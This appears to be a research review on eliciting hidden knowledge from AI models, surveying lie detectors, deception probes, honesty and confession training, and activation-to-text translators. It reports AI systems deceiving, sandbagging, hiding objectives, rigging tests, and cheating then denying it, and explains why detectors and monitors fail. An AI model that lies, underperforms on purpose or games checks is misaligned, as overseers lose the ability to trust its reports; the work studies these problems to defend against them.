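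The best detectors distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of 0.95. The comparison with Alice's hard questions matters because a detector that merely flagged difficult questions would be useless. However, the detectors may have responded partly to the name in the prompt. The models had trouble learning Bob's errors about who wrote which book, so they should have behaved similarly for Alice and Bob on those questions, but the two best detectors still had AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.88.

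Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried a much wider range of features and scoring rules. Some detectors did very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. They conclude that the approach may suit low-stakes uses, but that it needs better detectors and tests before anyone relies on it for higher-stakes ones. False alarms would be a further problem in the vault, since an honest answer about a new and complicated plan could also be unusual.

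### Does the test model know better?

This test works only if the model still represents the right answer internally when it gives the wrong one. Mallen and colleagues checked this in the quirky models by training a probe with correct labels on Bob's prompts. The probe recovered the correct answers from the final layer almost as well as for Alice's prompts, with an AUROC of 0.862 compared with 0.867.

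Several of the datasets use the question "Does Bob think that…?", so a quirky model that reports Bob's opinion is answering truthfully rather than lying. The experiments therefore show that a probe can find the truth about a city while the model reports someone's opinion about it, but they provide less evidence about a model that conceals what it knows.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples of deception that they can label with confidence. They borrow a scale from the study of animals, in which a stick insect misleads predators by its shape, an opossum plays dead by reflex, and a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. They put a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice in the same category as the opossum. ELK requires only that a model say something false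 while believing otherwise, whether or not it intends to mislead. Smith and colleagues point out that this is also hard to establish, because training a model to answer wrongly after a trigger might teach it that the trigger changes which answer is right.

Prompts cause a similar problem. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim. They think the prompt had changed what Gemini believed. By contrast, after prompts from the MASK benchmark, such as one that casts the model as a secret agent hiding a security breach from the President, telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself correctly again. A researcher who labeled every contradiction as a lie would count both cases, although Gemini may have believed its claim in the first and may have been playing a role in the second.

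The same doubt affects the deception probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They trained one probe by giving Llama-3.3-70B the same facts after instructions to be honest and after instructions to be dishonest, and another on short role-plays. In one of their test scenarios, the model plays a trading bot that acts on inside information and then has the chance to deny this to its manager. If the model treats the scenario as a story, the probe may have learned to recognize a character's dishonesty. It is unclear whether such a probe would help detect a model that is actually deceiving its developers.

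### Thirteen models with hidden beliefs

The UK government's AI Security Institute set out to build test models with better evidence of what the models believe. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) began *Did you lie?* by reviewing seven families of existing "model organisms", models that researchers have deliberately given a known fault. They found little evidence that most of these models believed the opposite of what they said, since several developers had checked only how the models behaved.

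The most common base model, Llama-3.3-70B, also gave unreliable answers about itself. With no special training, it answered yes to questions such as "Do you have a hidden objective?". For four traits from a published set of model organisms, it falsely answered that it had the trait in 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while two newer Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%.

Cooney and colleagues therefore used Qwen models that write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. They designed seven hidden behaviors and trained 13 models in all. One kind believes that the user is a woman and adapts its answers accordingly, but denies knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately does badly on mathematics questions in English but not in other languages. They trained each model in the following steps.

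1. Write a system prompt that describes the hidden behavior and tells the model to deny it.
2. Have Claude write about 2,000 questions, and have the Qwen model answer them with that prompt in place.
3. Have GPT-5.5 make small corrections to the answers and the reasoning.
4. Delete the system prompt and fine-tune the Qwen model on what remains.

They checked for the belief by discarding any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of it, and by testing some of the models on new tasks where the belief mattered but the question did not mention it. For example, to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, a model has to choose between the masculine "content" and the feminine "contente". The models with a belief about the user's gender relied on it in 60% of such cases for the older Qwen version and 78% for the newer one. Many of the tasks have good answers that don't depend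 on gender, so a perfect score was unlikely. An earlier model organism that was supposed to believe the user was female assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

For comparison, Cooney and colleagues told 31 open-weight models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, to lie about trivia. They used 64 prompts that encourage lying and 64 that encourage honesty, and kept only questions the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. The test covers many motives for lying, but some prompts might lead a model to believe the false answer, so the evidence of lying is weaker than for the trained models.

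The table gives the balanced accuracy of the four detectors tested. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | What it examines | Prompted lies | Trained liars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe, after Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations as the model replies to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
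| Unrelated questions | How strongly the model favors "yes" over "no" on 50 other questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Chain-of-thought judge | The written reasoning and the answer | 0.95 and 0.97 on the two Qwen base models | 0.82 |

The third detector, from *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023), is a classifier trained on GPT-3.5's answers to 48 follow-up questions. The researchers trained it on prompts under which GPT-3.5 usually stood by its false answers, to make it more likely that the model was playing a liar and not someone who was mistaken.

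### Why the detectors did worse

All four detectors tended to detect prompted lies better in more capable models, with rank correlations between performance and an index of capability ranging from 0.41 to 0.71. The two probes and the unrelated-questions detector lost much or all of their advantage over guessing when tested on models trained to lie.

Part of the drop in balanced accuracy comes from the threshold. The Apollo probe's AUROC fell only from 0.91 to 0.75, so it still ranked many lies above honest answers. But its threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary responses, and few of the new lies can have crossed it. For example, a detector that caught 6% of lies and wrongly flagged 2% of honest answers would have a balanced accuracy of 0.52. A developer who knew about the trained liars in advance could have chosen a better threshold, but detectors are meant to catch models that nobody knows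 are lying.

Cooney and colleagues also ran a control to test whether fine-tuning had caused the detectors' poor results. They gave an ordinary Qwen model the system prompt about the user's gender, which made it tell the same kind of lie without fine-tuning. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions detector were still at or near chance, so they failed to detect this kind of denial whether or not the model had learned it in training. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted model, so fine-tuning seems to have caused its drop in accuracy.

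The chain-of-thought judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, looks much stronger, but the selection of test cases helped it. Cooney and colleagues kept only responses whose reasoning revealed the belief and then gave the judge that same reasoning, so the test excluded models that lied without writing down what they knew. On prompted lies, the judge scored only 0.53 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.60 for Gemma 3 27B, which answer directly and so give it no reasoning to read.

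This bias is hard to avoid because researchers can prove that a test model is lying only if they can detect what it believes. Every model known to be lying is therefore one that some method can catch. Smith and colleagues describe a related problem with labels taken from the chain of thought. These labels count deception as honest whenever the model does not mention it there, so they cannot show whether a detector responds to deception or only to talk of it.

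Even a smaller error can change a published score substantially. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught 96% of deceptive role-play answers while flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens (words or parts of words) instead of the average score of each response. With the threshold calculated as the paper describes, the probe caught 73.2% of the deceptive answers.

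### What the probes were responding to

Later experiments help explain the failures. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues had three models adopt 15 personas with false beliefs, among them a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They counted an answer as false if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. On Llama-3.3-70B, most of the eight earlier probes they tested separated true answers from false ones well, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94.

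In that test, however, every false answer followed a persona prompt and every true answer followed the ordinary prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the prompt. When von Klinski and colleagues put both true and false answers after the persona prompt, the Did-You-Lie probe's score fell from 0.901 to 0.328. The score of the probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained on opposing instructions fell from 0.862 to 0.438. Both scores are below 0.5, which means the probes tended to rate false answers as more truthful than true ones.

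One reason was that models usually both obey instructions and tell the truth, so a probe trained to detect truth can learn to detect obedience instead. In another test, the instruction was to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The correct answer appeared in round brackets and a wrong answer in square brackets. All but one of the earlier probes tended to rate the wrong answer, which used the requested brackets, as more truthful. The remaining probe failed elsewhere.

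Another of their tests examines whether a probe reads the model's knowledge or somebody else's opinion. The prompt gives the model a persona, Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but may or may not say so. Several of the earlier probes almost always matched the correct arithmetic rather than Nora's belief. This is good evidence that a labeled probe can separate truth from a false belief held by someone in the prompt. It is an easy case, though, because the model is certain of the correct answer and the prompt states Nora's belief, whereas the vault's predictor would have to infer what a guard believes.

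Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on simple facts, adding questions where the system prompt requires the wrong answer, so that obedience and truth conflict in part of the training data. The new probe reached 0.976 with the shared persona prompt and stayed at 0.90 or above on all three models. Better training data can therefore fix a known confusion, but this doesn't rule out unknown ones. One sign of them is that the Did-You-Lie probe on Gemma 4 scored 0.171 with the shared persona prompt, even though it had passed the tests for obedience, for persona beliefs and for how likely an answer is.

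Fine-tuning a whole model to recognize its own lies has also generalized poorly. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained Gemma 3 models to answer questions such as "Did you lie?" about their own responses. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. The labels were uncertain, since about a quarter changed when GPT-5 reviewed the cases with full information.

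In some of those cases, the model may have had no knowledge to elicit. Hopkins and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with one option starred, after examples in which the starred option was always right. When the star marked a wrong option, models often chose it and justified it with facts about the subject, never mentioning the star. The part of the computation that produces the explanation may have no information about what decided the choice. The explanation would then be false, but the model would not have concealed anything it could have reported.

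Results from a July 2026 contest confirmed that probes often fail on unfamiliar lies. Nineteen teams, including EleutherAI, submitted lie detectors for models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. On the harder of two datasets, the organizers' probes mostly performed close to chance. Each of the five linear probes EleutherAI tested gave reversed results on at least one unfamiliar dataset.

The best entry that used only the conversation had an average AUROC of 0.926, and adding information from inside the model raised this to 0.945. That entry had a smaller trusted model answer the question itself before checking the suspect model's claims. This works well when the smaller model has the relevant knowledge, but it helps little when only the suspect model has it.

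### From planted beliefs to natural ones

What a guard can take from these experiments is an error rate for models with planted beliefs. Suppose the Did-You-Lie probe catches 31% of false denials and wrongly flags 1% of true ones, which would give its measured balanced accuracy of 0.65. If 10% of a model's denials are false, a denial that the probe does not flag is still false about 7% of the time:

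0.10 × 0.69 / (0.10 × 0.69 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 0.07

Cooney and colleagues consider it plausible that lie detectors will be one useful tool among several for finding models that need closer inspection. But they think detectors are far from being able to support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has a dangerous goal, with probability of at least 95%". Even on prompted lies, their best probe for GLM 5.1, one of the most capable models they tested, had a balanced accuracy of only 0.91.

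Applying the measured rate to another model also assumes that its lies are represented internally in the same way as the planted ones. Cooney and colleagues planted beliefs in two closely related base models by imitating the effect of a prompt. A model that learned to deceive during its original training might represent its beliefs very differently. The tested models also were not trained to evade the detectors, and a capable model that recognized the test might behave differently, for example by lying clumsily during the test and more carefully in use.

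One proposal is a contest in which one team trains models to lie undetected and another tries to catch them. This would test detectors more realistically, but the first team would still have to prove what its models believe. In the SmartVault example, it would have to show that its predictor had worked out the photograph trick, using some trace of that knowledge that people can already read.

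## Experiments in training models to give consistent and honest answers

Some researchers try to change a model's answers, which probes leave unchanged, by training the model on labels, rewards or examples that favor honesty. If such a method worked on questions whose answers people can't check, a guard could ask the vault's AI about the camera and believe the reply.

### Labels that predict one another

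Like contrast-consistent search, the method that Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) describe in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* uses what a model has learned without relying on human labels. They call it internal coherence maximization (ICM). It starts with a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text and has had no further training. The algorithm uses this model to label a large set of claims "true" or "false", and then fine-tunes it on those labels. It searches for labels with a high score:

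score = α × Σ log P(label of claim i | claim i and all the other labeled claims) − number of contradictions

The sum measures mutual predictability, which is how well the model can guess each label from the rest. It is high if the labels all follow one concept that the model understands. Simple rules identify the contradictions, such as the rule that two different answers to the same question can't both be true. The number α sets the balance between the two terms.

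For example, the claims might be "25 + 13 = 38", "25 + 13 = 48" and "38 − 13 = 25". With α = 1 and invented probabilities, four of the eight possible labelings might score as follows.

| Labels, in order | Probability of each label, given the other two | Sum of logs | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, false, true | 0.90 | −0.32 | 0 | −0.32 |
| True, true, true | 0.95 | −0.15 | 1 | −1.15 |
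| False, false, false | 0.70 | −1.07 | 0 | −1.07 |
| False, true, false | 0.40 | −2.75 | 0 | −2.75 |

Labels are easiest to predict when they are all "true", but then they contradict each other. The reversed labels in the last row are consistent, but the model has trouble predicting them because it would have to infer that "true" means false.

With thousands of claims, nobody can try every labeling, so the algorithm searches step by step.

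1. Label a few claims at random, typically eight.
2. Pick another claim and give it the label that the model considers most probable in view of the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent ways of labeling the two claims and keep the best one.
4. Accept the change if the score rises. If the score falls by d, accept it with probability exp(−d/T), where T shrinks during the search. Early on, the search can therefore escape from a bad start.

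Wen and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 models. They compared the method's labels with correct labels, except on one task, where they compared them with labels from people.

| Task | Accuracy after training on ICM's labels | Accuracy after training on other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a solution to a math problem is correct | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Separate true answers from common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
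| Choose the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |
| Choose the blog post that a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

The blog task matters most for ELK because people are bad at it. Five annotators got about 60% of the test pairs right, so a reporter that imitated them would have done much worse than ICM did. The researchers could check the answers because the bloggers had stated their gender. The model may have learned how gender relates to style from other text by people who stated their gender, but no text describes a kind of tampering that nobody has discovered.

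In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues put labeled examples in the models' prompts instead of training on them. ICM's labels worked better than equally accurate labels with randomly placed errors, perhaps because even ICM's wrong labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. ELK aims for this kind of honesty, in which a model's answers reflect its mistakes as well as its knowledge.

Wen and colleagues also built a task to make ICM fail. They counted the poem that mentioned the sun as the better of each pair, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. They conclude that the method can elicit only concepts that are already "salient" to the pretrained model.

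Farquhar and colleagues objected that many features besides knowledge satisfy logical rules. Wen and colleagues accept this but reply that mutual predictability addresses it. Mutual predictability rules out opinions with no pattern, such as Alice's random views of films, because nobody could guess one of her views from the others. But it doesn't rule out the beliefs of a guard who watches the footage. When a photograph fits perfectly over the lens, the direct translator labels "Nobody touched the camera" false, "Someone touched the camera" true and "The footage shows the real room" false. The human simulator gives each claim the opposite label. Both sets of labels are consistent, and in each set every label follows from the other two.

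The choice then depends on which concept the pretrained model infers more readily. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) makes this precise by showing that the most coherent behavior is the one with the shortest description under the pretrained model. ICM therefore resembles the complexity penalty from 2021 and shares its weakness if a guard's beliefs are simpler to describe than the truth about the vault. Wen and colleagues still want people to check that a model interprets a concept as intended, but people can check only the cases they understand.

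### Learning from a weaker teacher

An earlier approach keeps the flawed labels and relies on a stronger model to become more accurate than the labels it is trained on. In 2023, Burns and other researchers fine-tuned strong models on labels from weaker ones. The student models became more accurate than their teachers, and the researchers called this weak-to-strong generalization. Harris and colleagues summarize the results as showing that a student avoided some of its teacher's errors but not all. Students were more accurate if they first trained on unlabeled material related to the task, which suggests that the labels work partly by identifying a concept the student already has.

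The remaining errors are likely to be systematic. A guard's mistake about well-fitted photographs is systematic, so a student trained on the guard's labels would probably learn it.

### Telling the model who is judging

Harris and colleagues' own method, evaluation-conditioned training, describes the evaluator in each training prompt to indicate how good the feedback is. After training, the developer describes a better evaluator than any in the training data and hopes the model will answer accordingly.

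Models trained this way endorsed 21.6% of a user's wrong answers to arithmetic problems, compared with 47.4% for the original model and 47.6% for models trained with randomly shuffled descriptions. The improvement therefore did not come from the extra text or from the training alone.

A second experiment used political writing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote responses from four editorial viewpoints, two progressive and two conservative, to 3,240 pairs of prompts. Harris and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these responses, naming the viewpoint in each prompt. They then asked the fine-tuned model to write for an "unbiased" evaluator, a description absent from the training data. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the resulting responses treated both sides of an issue alike.

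| Model | Even-handed responses |
|---|---|
| Trained without descriptions | 49.8% |
| Trained with shuffled descriptions | 49.4% |
| Trained with correct descriptions | 64.8% |
| Not trained on the slanted responses | 82.0% |

The descriptions therefore recovered a little under half of what the slanted training had cost:

(64.8 − 49.8) / (82.0 − 49.8) ≈ 0.47

Harris and colleagues respond that the last row is not a fair comparison, because that model had no slant to overcome. Their response is reasonable if a developer has only flawed feedback to train on, as with ELK. They also caution that the judge may have favored the style of the model that wrote the training data, because the two belong to the same family.

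In the vault example, the training prompts could describe real guards, some with one blurry camera and others with five good ones. The developer would then ask for an answer that satisfies an evaluator who knows everything the predictor knows. A reporter that correctly simulated this evaluator would give the same honest answers as the direct translator. But another reporter might treat every description of a superhuman evaluator as a description of the best real guard. Both reporters would fit the training data equally well, and the theorem of Friedl and colleagues applies to this situation.

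Harris and colleagues discuss a similar objection, that a model might use the description only to identify which real evaluator is grading it, and ignore descriptions that match nobody. They reply that a description helps the model whenever it adds any information about the evaluator, so training should encourage the model to treat descriptions as accurate, though they are uncertain about this. They also address the objection that the descriptions will contain mistakes, arguing that it is easier to describe how one gave feedback than to give the right feedback. For example, a developer who knows that guards can't see behind the lens can at least include that in the description.

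### Fine-tuning on honest answers

A more direct method, honesty fine-tuning, trains a model on examples of honesty about ordinary subjects in the hope that it will also be honest about others. Anthropic published a test of this idea in November 2025. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of that month's papers, the test covered 32 model organisms. The summary *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models* reports that fine-tuning raised honesty from 27% to 65%, so about half of the dishonesty remained. The models could often recognize their own lies when asked to classify them separately, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.88.

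It is hard to show that a model organism has the knowledge it appears to conceal, so *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) used models whose developers had already trained them to conceal facts. Qwen3 models often give false answers about subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, but they sometimes answer correctly, so they have at least some of the knowledge.

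Casademunt and colleagues fine-tuned two of these models on examples unrelated to censored subjects. In some, the assistant answered honestly despite a prompt that encouraged deception. In others, it deceived the user and then admitted it. They asked each of 90 test questions ten times and counted how many known facts appeared in the answers. For the smaller model, the share rose from 26% to 73%. The training examples contained none of these facts, so the model must have learned them before the fine-tuning.

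The examples may have worked for a reason other than their honesty. Ordinary chat data also made the models more truthful, possibly because any further training weakened the censorship. Honest examples still worked better than ordinary chat, and chat data with answers from DeepSeek, another Chinese model, made the models less honest. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes a sharper test that trained a model on reasoning ending in either true or false answers, then used the same censorship questions. The training changed the model's behavior equally whether the answers were true or false.

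No technique that Casademunt and colleagues tried removed all the false answers. The successes also depended on how the models had learned the facts. They learned about Tiananmen by predicting text in which people stated what happened, and only later learned to hide it, so fine-tuning could restore their earlier tendency to state it. The vault's predictor learned about tampering from footage and never had a tendency to describe it in words. A human simulator trained on the predictor's activations isn't suppressing an honest answer, so this kind of training may have nothing to restore.

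Researchers can also train a model to admit what it did. *Off-policy honesty training generalizes better*, by Chaurasia, Tan and Li, describes a way to do this called self-report fine-tuning. In each training conversation, the model answers a factual question, and half of these answers are false. The user then asks whether the model lied, and it gives the correct reply.

*Spilling the Beans* (2025) reports that training on about 770 such examples was enough to make models admit hidden objectives. The objectives came from the system prompt, and some prompts also ordered the model to keep them secret or supplied a false objective as a decoy. Interrogators identified the models with hidden objectives with an F1 score of 0.98, compared with 0 for models without the training. F1 is 1 only if a detector catches every case and raises no false alarms. The interrogators also recovered between 28%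 and 100% of the details of the objectives.

In this test, the objective was written in the prompt, so an honest model only had to repeat it, but the predictor's conclusion about the photograph is not written anywhere. Chaurasia and colleagues also found that the training caused more factual mistakes on questions like those in the training data. Admissions need checking too, because Cooney and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B often admits to faults that nobody trained into it.

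### Paying separately for a confession

OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, uses rewards instead of examples to train models to admit faults in their answers. After the model answers a request, the trainer asks for a second output, called a confession, which lists what a good answer should have achieved and whether the first answer achieved it. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty. The model keeps any reward it earned by cheating on the original task, so it loses nothing by admitting the cheating. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to an anonymous tip line through which the model can turn itself in.

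Barak and colleagues argue that an honest confession is the easiest way for a model to earn the reward, even if the model could also fool the judge of its confessions. They don't claim that this judge is harder to fool than the judge of the model's answers. If the judge accepts honest admissions with probability c and false denials with probability d, training favors honesty whenever c is greater than d. For example, if the judge accepts half of all false denials, it needs to accept only slightly more than half of honest admissions. A coding assistant that has rigged a test should find it easy to convince the judge, because it can point to the line of code that rigs the test.

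One experiment tested the argument with a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge got worse at noticing failures during training. The same weak judge also graded the confessions, yet they became more accurate over time and were eventually right in nearly 100% of the cases where the letter had failed.

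In a later comparison across several kinds of misbehavior, confession training generally made models more likely to admit that they had failed an objective. The exception was a test in which the model was told that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. The model appeared to confess less often on this test after training than before. On inspection, most of these cases were borderline, with the model admitting that its answers were wrong but not saying why it gave them.

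The inequality between c and d also applies to confessions in the vault example. When a photograph covers the lens, the honest admission is easy to verify, because a guard can walk over and find the tape. But a guard who only watches the footage also believes the denial. If c and d are both 1, training does not favor honesty. If guards inspect the room after a random 5% of denials, d falls to 0.95 and the admission earns more.

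Now suppose that the tampering relies on an effect in the computer's transistors that no person understands. The admission might convince the judge 30% of the time, and inspections wouldn't expose the denial, so training would reward the denial. Confessions therefore make a model honest about facts that people would miss by themselves but can confirm once someone points them out. A human simulator wouldn't report these facts, but a solution to ELK would also have to cover facts that people can't confirm.

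Barak and colleagues also note that a model confesses less reliably when it failed through confusion than when it misbehaved on purpose, and that it may answer the developers' questions honestly but leave out what they never thought to ask about. Denials remain common. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the AI Security Institute gave five leading models computer security tasks in July 2026. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

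### Asking a model about itself

A guard could also ask the AI about its own state, such as whether it is guessing or hiding something. A reliable answer requires introspection, meaning that the answer depends on the state it describes and not just on what people have written about AI systems.

Most recent experiments test this by concept injection. A researcher finds the pattern of activations that goes with a concept, such as the ocean, adds it to the model's activations, and asks the model whether it notices an unusual thought. The right answer is known because the researcher put the thought there. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) found that models could sometimes detect and name an injected concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best of the models tested, but Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

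*Latent Introspection* (Kulveit, 2026) reports a result that closely resembles ELK. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters denied noticing concepts injected into it, but its middle layers carried a clear signal of the injection, which weakened in the final layers. When the prompt contained accurate information about how AI introspection works, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. The prompt therefore elicited knowledge that the model's ordinary answers denied, though the model still missed most of the injections.

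In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) doubt that such results show introspection. They say introspection requires a model to use information that an outsider couldn't get from the input, and to represent its own internal state as such instead of merely reacting to it. In one type of earlier experiment, models had to predict labels derived from their own activations, but Singh and colleagues found that classifiers that saw only the input did as well. In another, models had to detect tampering with their activations, but they couldn't reliably distinguish this from changes to the input text, so they may have detected only that something was unusual.

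An injection could also bias a model toward answering "yes", which would look like detection. *Introspection or entropy?* therefore checks whether injections make models answer "yes" more often to unrelated factual questions, and concludes that current open models fail its criteria for introspection. In *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman trained a small model that detected injected concepts every time and named them 84% of the time, but the skill carried over only slightly to related tasks.

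In *LLM Introspection*, a review published on December 4, 2026, Shiller (2026) repeated the main experiments on many models. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and finds that much of what looks like introspection can be explained without it. For instance, some models may deny having noticed anything because they have learned to deny having mental states at all. Shiller does not rule out introspection. The most promising candidates are models whose internals only their developers can examine, and Shiller argues that those developers now have to show that their models are different.

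Some of the guard's questions don't require introspection. "Did anyone touch the camera?" is about the vault, so a system could answer it from what it knows without representing that it knows it. But when the answer is no, the guard will also want to know how sure the system is, and the evidence on that is discouraging. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict whether they would answer factual questions correctly. The models' confidence tracked their accuracy on questions close to the training data, but on other subjects it tracked only how consistently they gave the same answer.

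Models also seem to know little about themselves as individuals. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) reports quick experiments from December 2026 in which leading models knew which family they belonged to but not which version they were, and recent ones underestimated their abilities. Variengien suggests that models rely more on information about older models in their training data than on evidence from their own behavior. If so, a model's account of itself can also be a kind of human simulation, since it repeats what an informed reader would expect of an AI.

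The finding about confidence is a more serious problem for the vault. If a photograph perfectly covers the camera's view, a human simulator will answer "nobody touched the camera" every time the guard asks. If its reported confidence tracks consistency, it will be most confident in this false answer when guards can't see the tampering.

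## Translating activations into sentences, in tests and in audits of released models

Asking the vault's AI about itself is of little use if it is most confident in its answer when the guard can't see the tampering. The guard could instead give the AI's activations to a second model to translate into words. A probe also reads activations, but it only scores a question chosen in advance, whereas the translation might include a photograph over the lens that no one had thought to ask about.

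### Answering questions about activations

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced an early method of this kind, LatentQA, in 2024. To train a translator, they needed activations whose contents they knew. As the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, they had a commercial language model write prompts that give the target model a trait or goal, along with questions and answers about it. For instance, a system prompt might tell an assistant to be formal. The translator receives the assistant's activations and the question "What is the assistant's tone?", and learns to answer "Formal and professional".

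Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained translators on about 1 million more varied examples:

- 64,000 questions about system prompts, taken from LatentQA
- 336,000 yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive or a statement is true
- 600,000 exercises in predicting the words just before or after the point in a text where the researchers recorded the activations

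An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the target model. Its prompt contains a question and a placeholder for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the target's activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder, after scaling v to the same length as h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The oracle then answers in ordinary language. It is a reporter trained on questions with known answers, so its training could also produce a human simulator.

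### Secrets planted in models

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to withhold information. Twenty "Taboo" models give hints about a secret word but never say it. Of the other models, some act on a belief about the user's gender but deny having that belief, and others follow an encoded instruction without revealing it. The oracles were not trained on activations from any fine-tuned model.

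In the Taboo test, the researchers demanded the word from the model, which refused. They then asked the oracle, "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that reads a model's internals. For the encoded instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier tool 52%. But on one of the three kinds of secret, the oracle did worse than having the model continue a text beginning with words like "The secret is", which needs no access to the internals.

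An oracle could answer many questions correctly by recovering the input text from the activations and reasoning about it, a shortcut called text inversion. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people, recorded activations from prompts containing only a name, and asked the oracle for facts such as the person's favorite food. Oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained oracles, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The open models themselves answered over 80% of such questions when asked directly, so their oracles missed most of what the models could say. The knowledge may have been hard to find, since the open models fell to near chance when asked yes-or-no versions of the questions.

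The oracles also answer even when they have little evidence, because they are not trained to express uncertainty. If a guard gets a confident "nobody touched the camera" from an oracle, that answer could be a guess prompted by the question.

### Describing an activation well enough to rebuild it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic present a method that needs neither questions nor labeled answers. They train two copies of the target model together. The verbalizer receives an activation and describes it in text, and the reconstructor is trained to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The pair is called a natural language autoencoder (NLA).

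1. Run the target model on a text and record an activation h at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. Have the verbalizer write several descriptions of h.
3. Have the reconstructor turn each description into an estimate ĥ.
4. Adjust the reconstructor to bring ĥ closer to h, and reward the verbalizer for the descriptions that gave the smallest errors.

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

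FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned h̄, whatever the text, would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the average squared distance from activations is 0.50 to h̄ and 0.15 to their reconstructions, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. The NLAs for three Claude models reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require readable text, and some early runs produced garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start, training both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and then penalize the verbalizer for drifting far from that style. The warm start alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

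The design resembles the most common winning idea in ARC's 2022 contest, and ARC's objection about hidden codes applies to it too. Researchers can use NLAs to look for such codes in real models.

### Whether the descriptions become more informative

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions on five tasks with known answers, such as identifying a user's gender or occupation from context. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models, though some gains were small, such as Claude Opus 4.6's rise from 83% to 86% on one task. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the results show that the descriptions carry information but not that they reveal anything hidden.

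Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested a case closer to ELK. They looked for facts that help a model predict text but can't be reported well by the model. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, a book's period and an essay writer's native language, using 32 wordings of the request. With almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The activations therefore held information that Qwen could not use when asked directly.

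Claude Opus 4.8 answered these questions much better than Qwen from the text alone. For a small model, a stronger model reading the text can therefore replace the translator and also check it, but no stronger model would be available for the AI guarding the vault.

Scores for identifying a book's period and for naming the technique behind a mathematical answer rose over the first 100 rounds of training and then fell, although reconstruction kept improving until round 500. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details useful for reconstructing the activation may crowd out details useful to an auditor.

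### An auditing game

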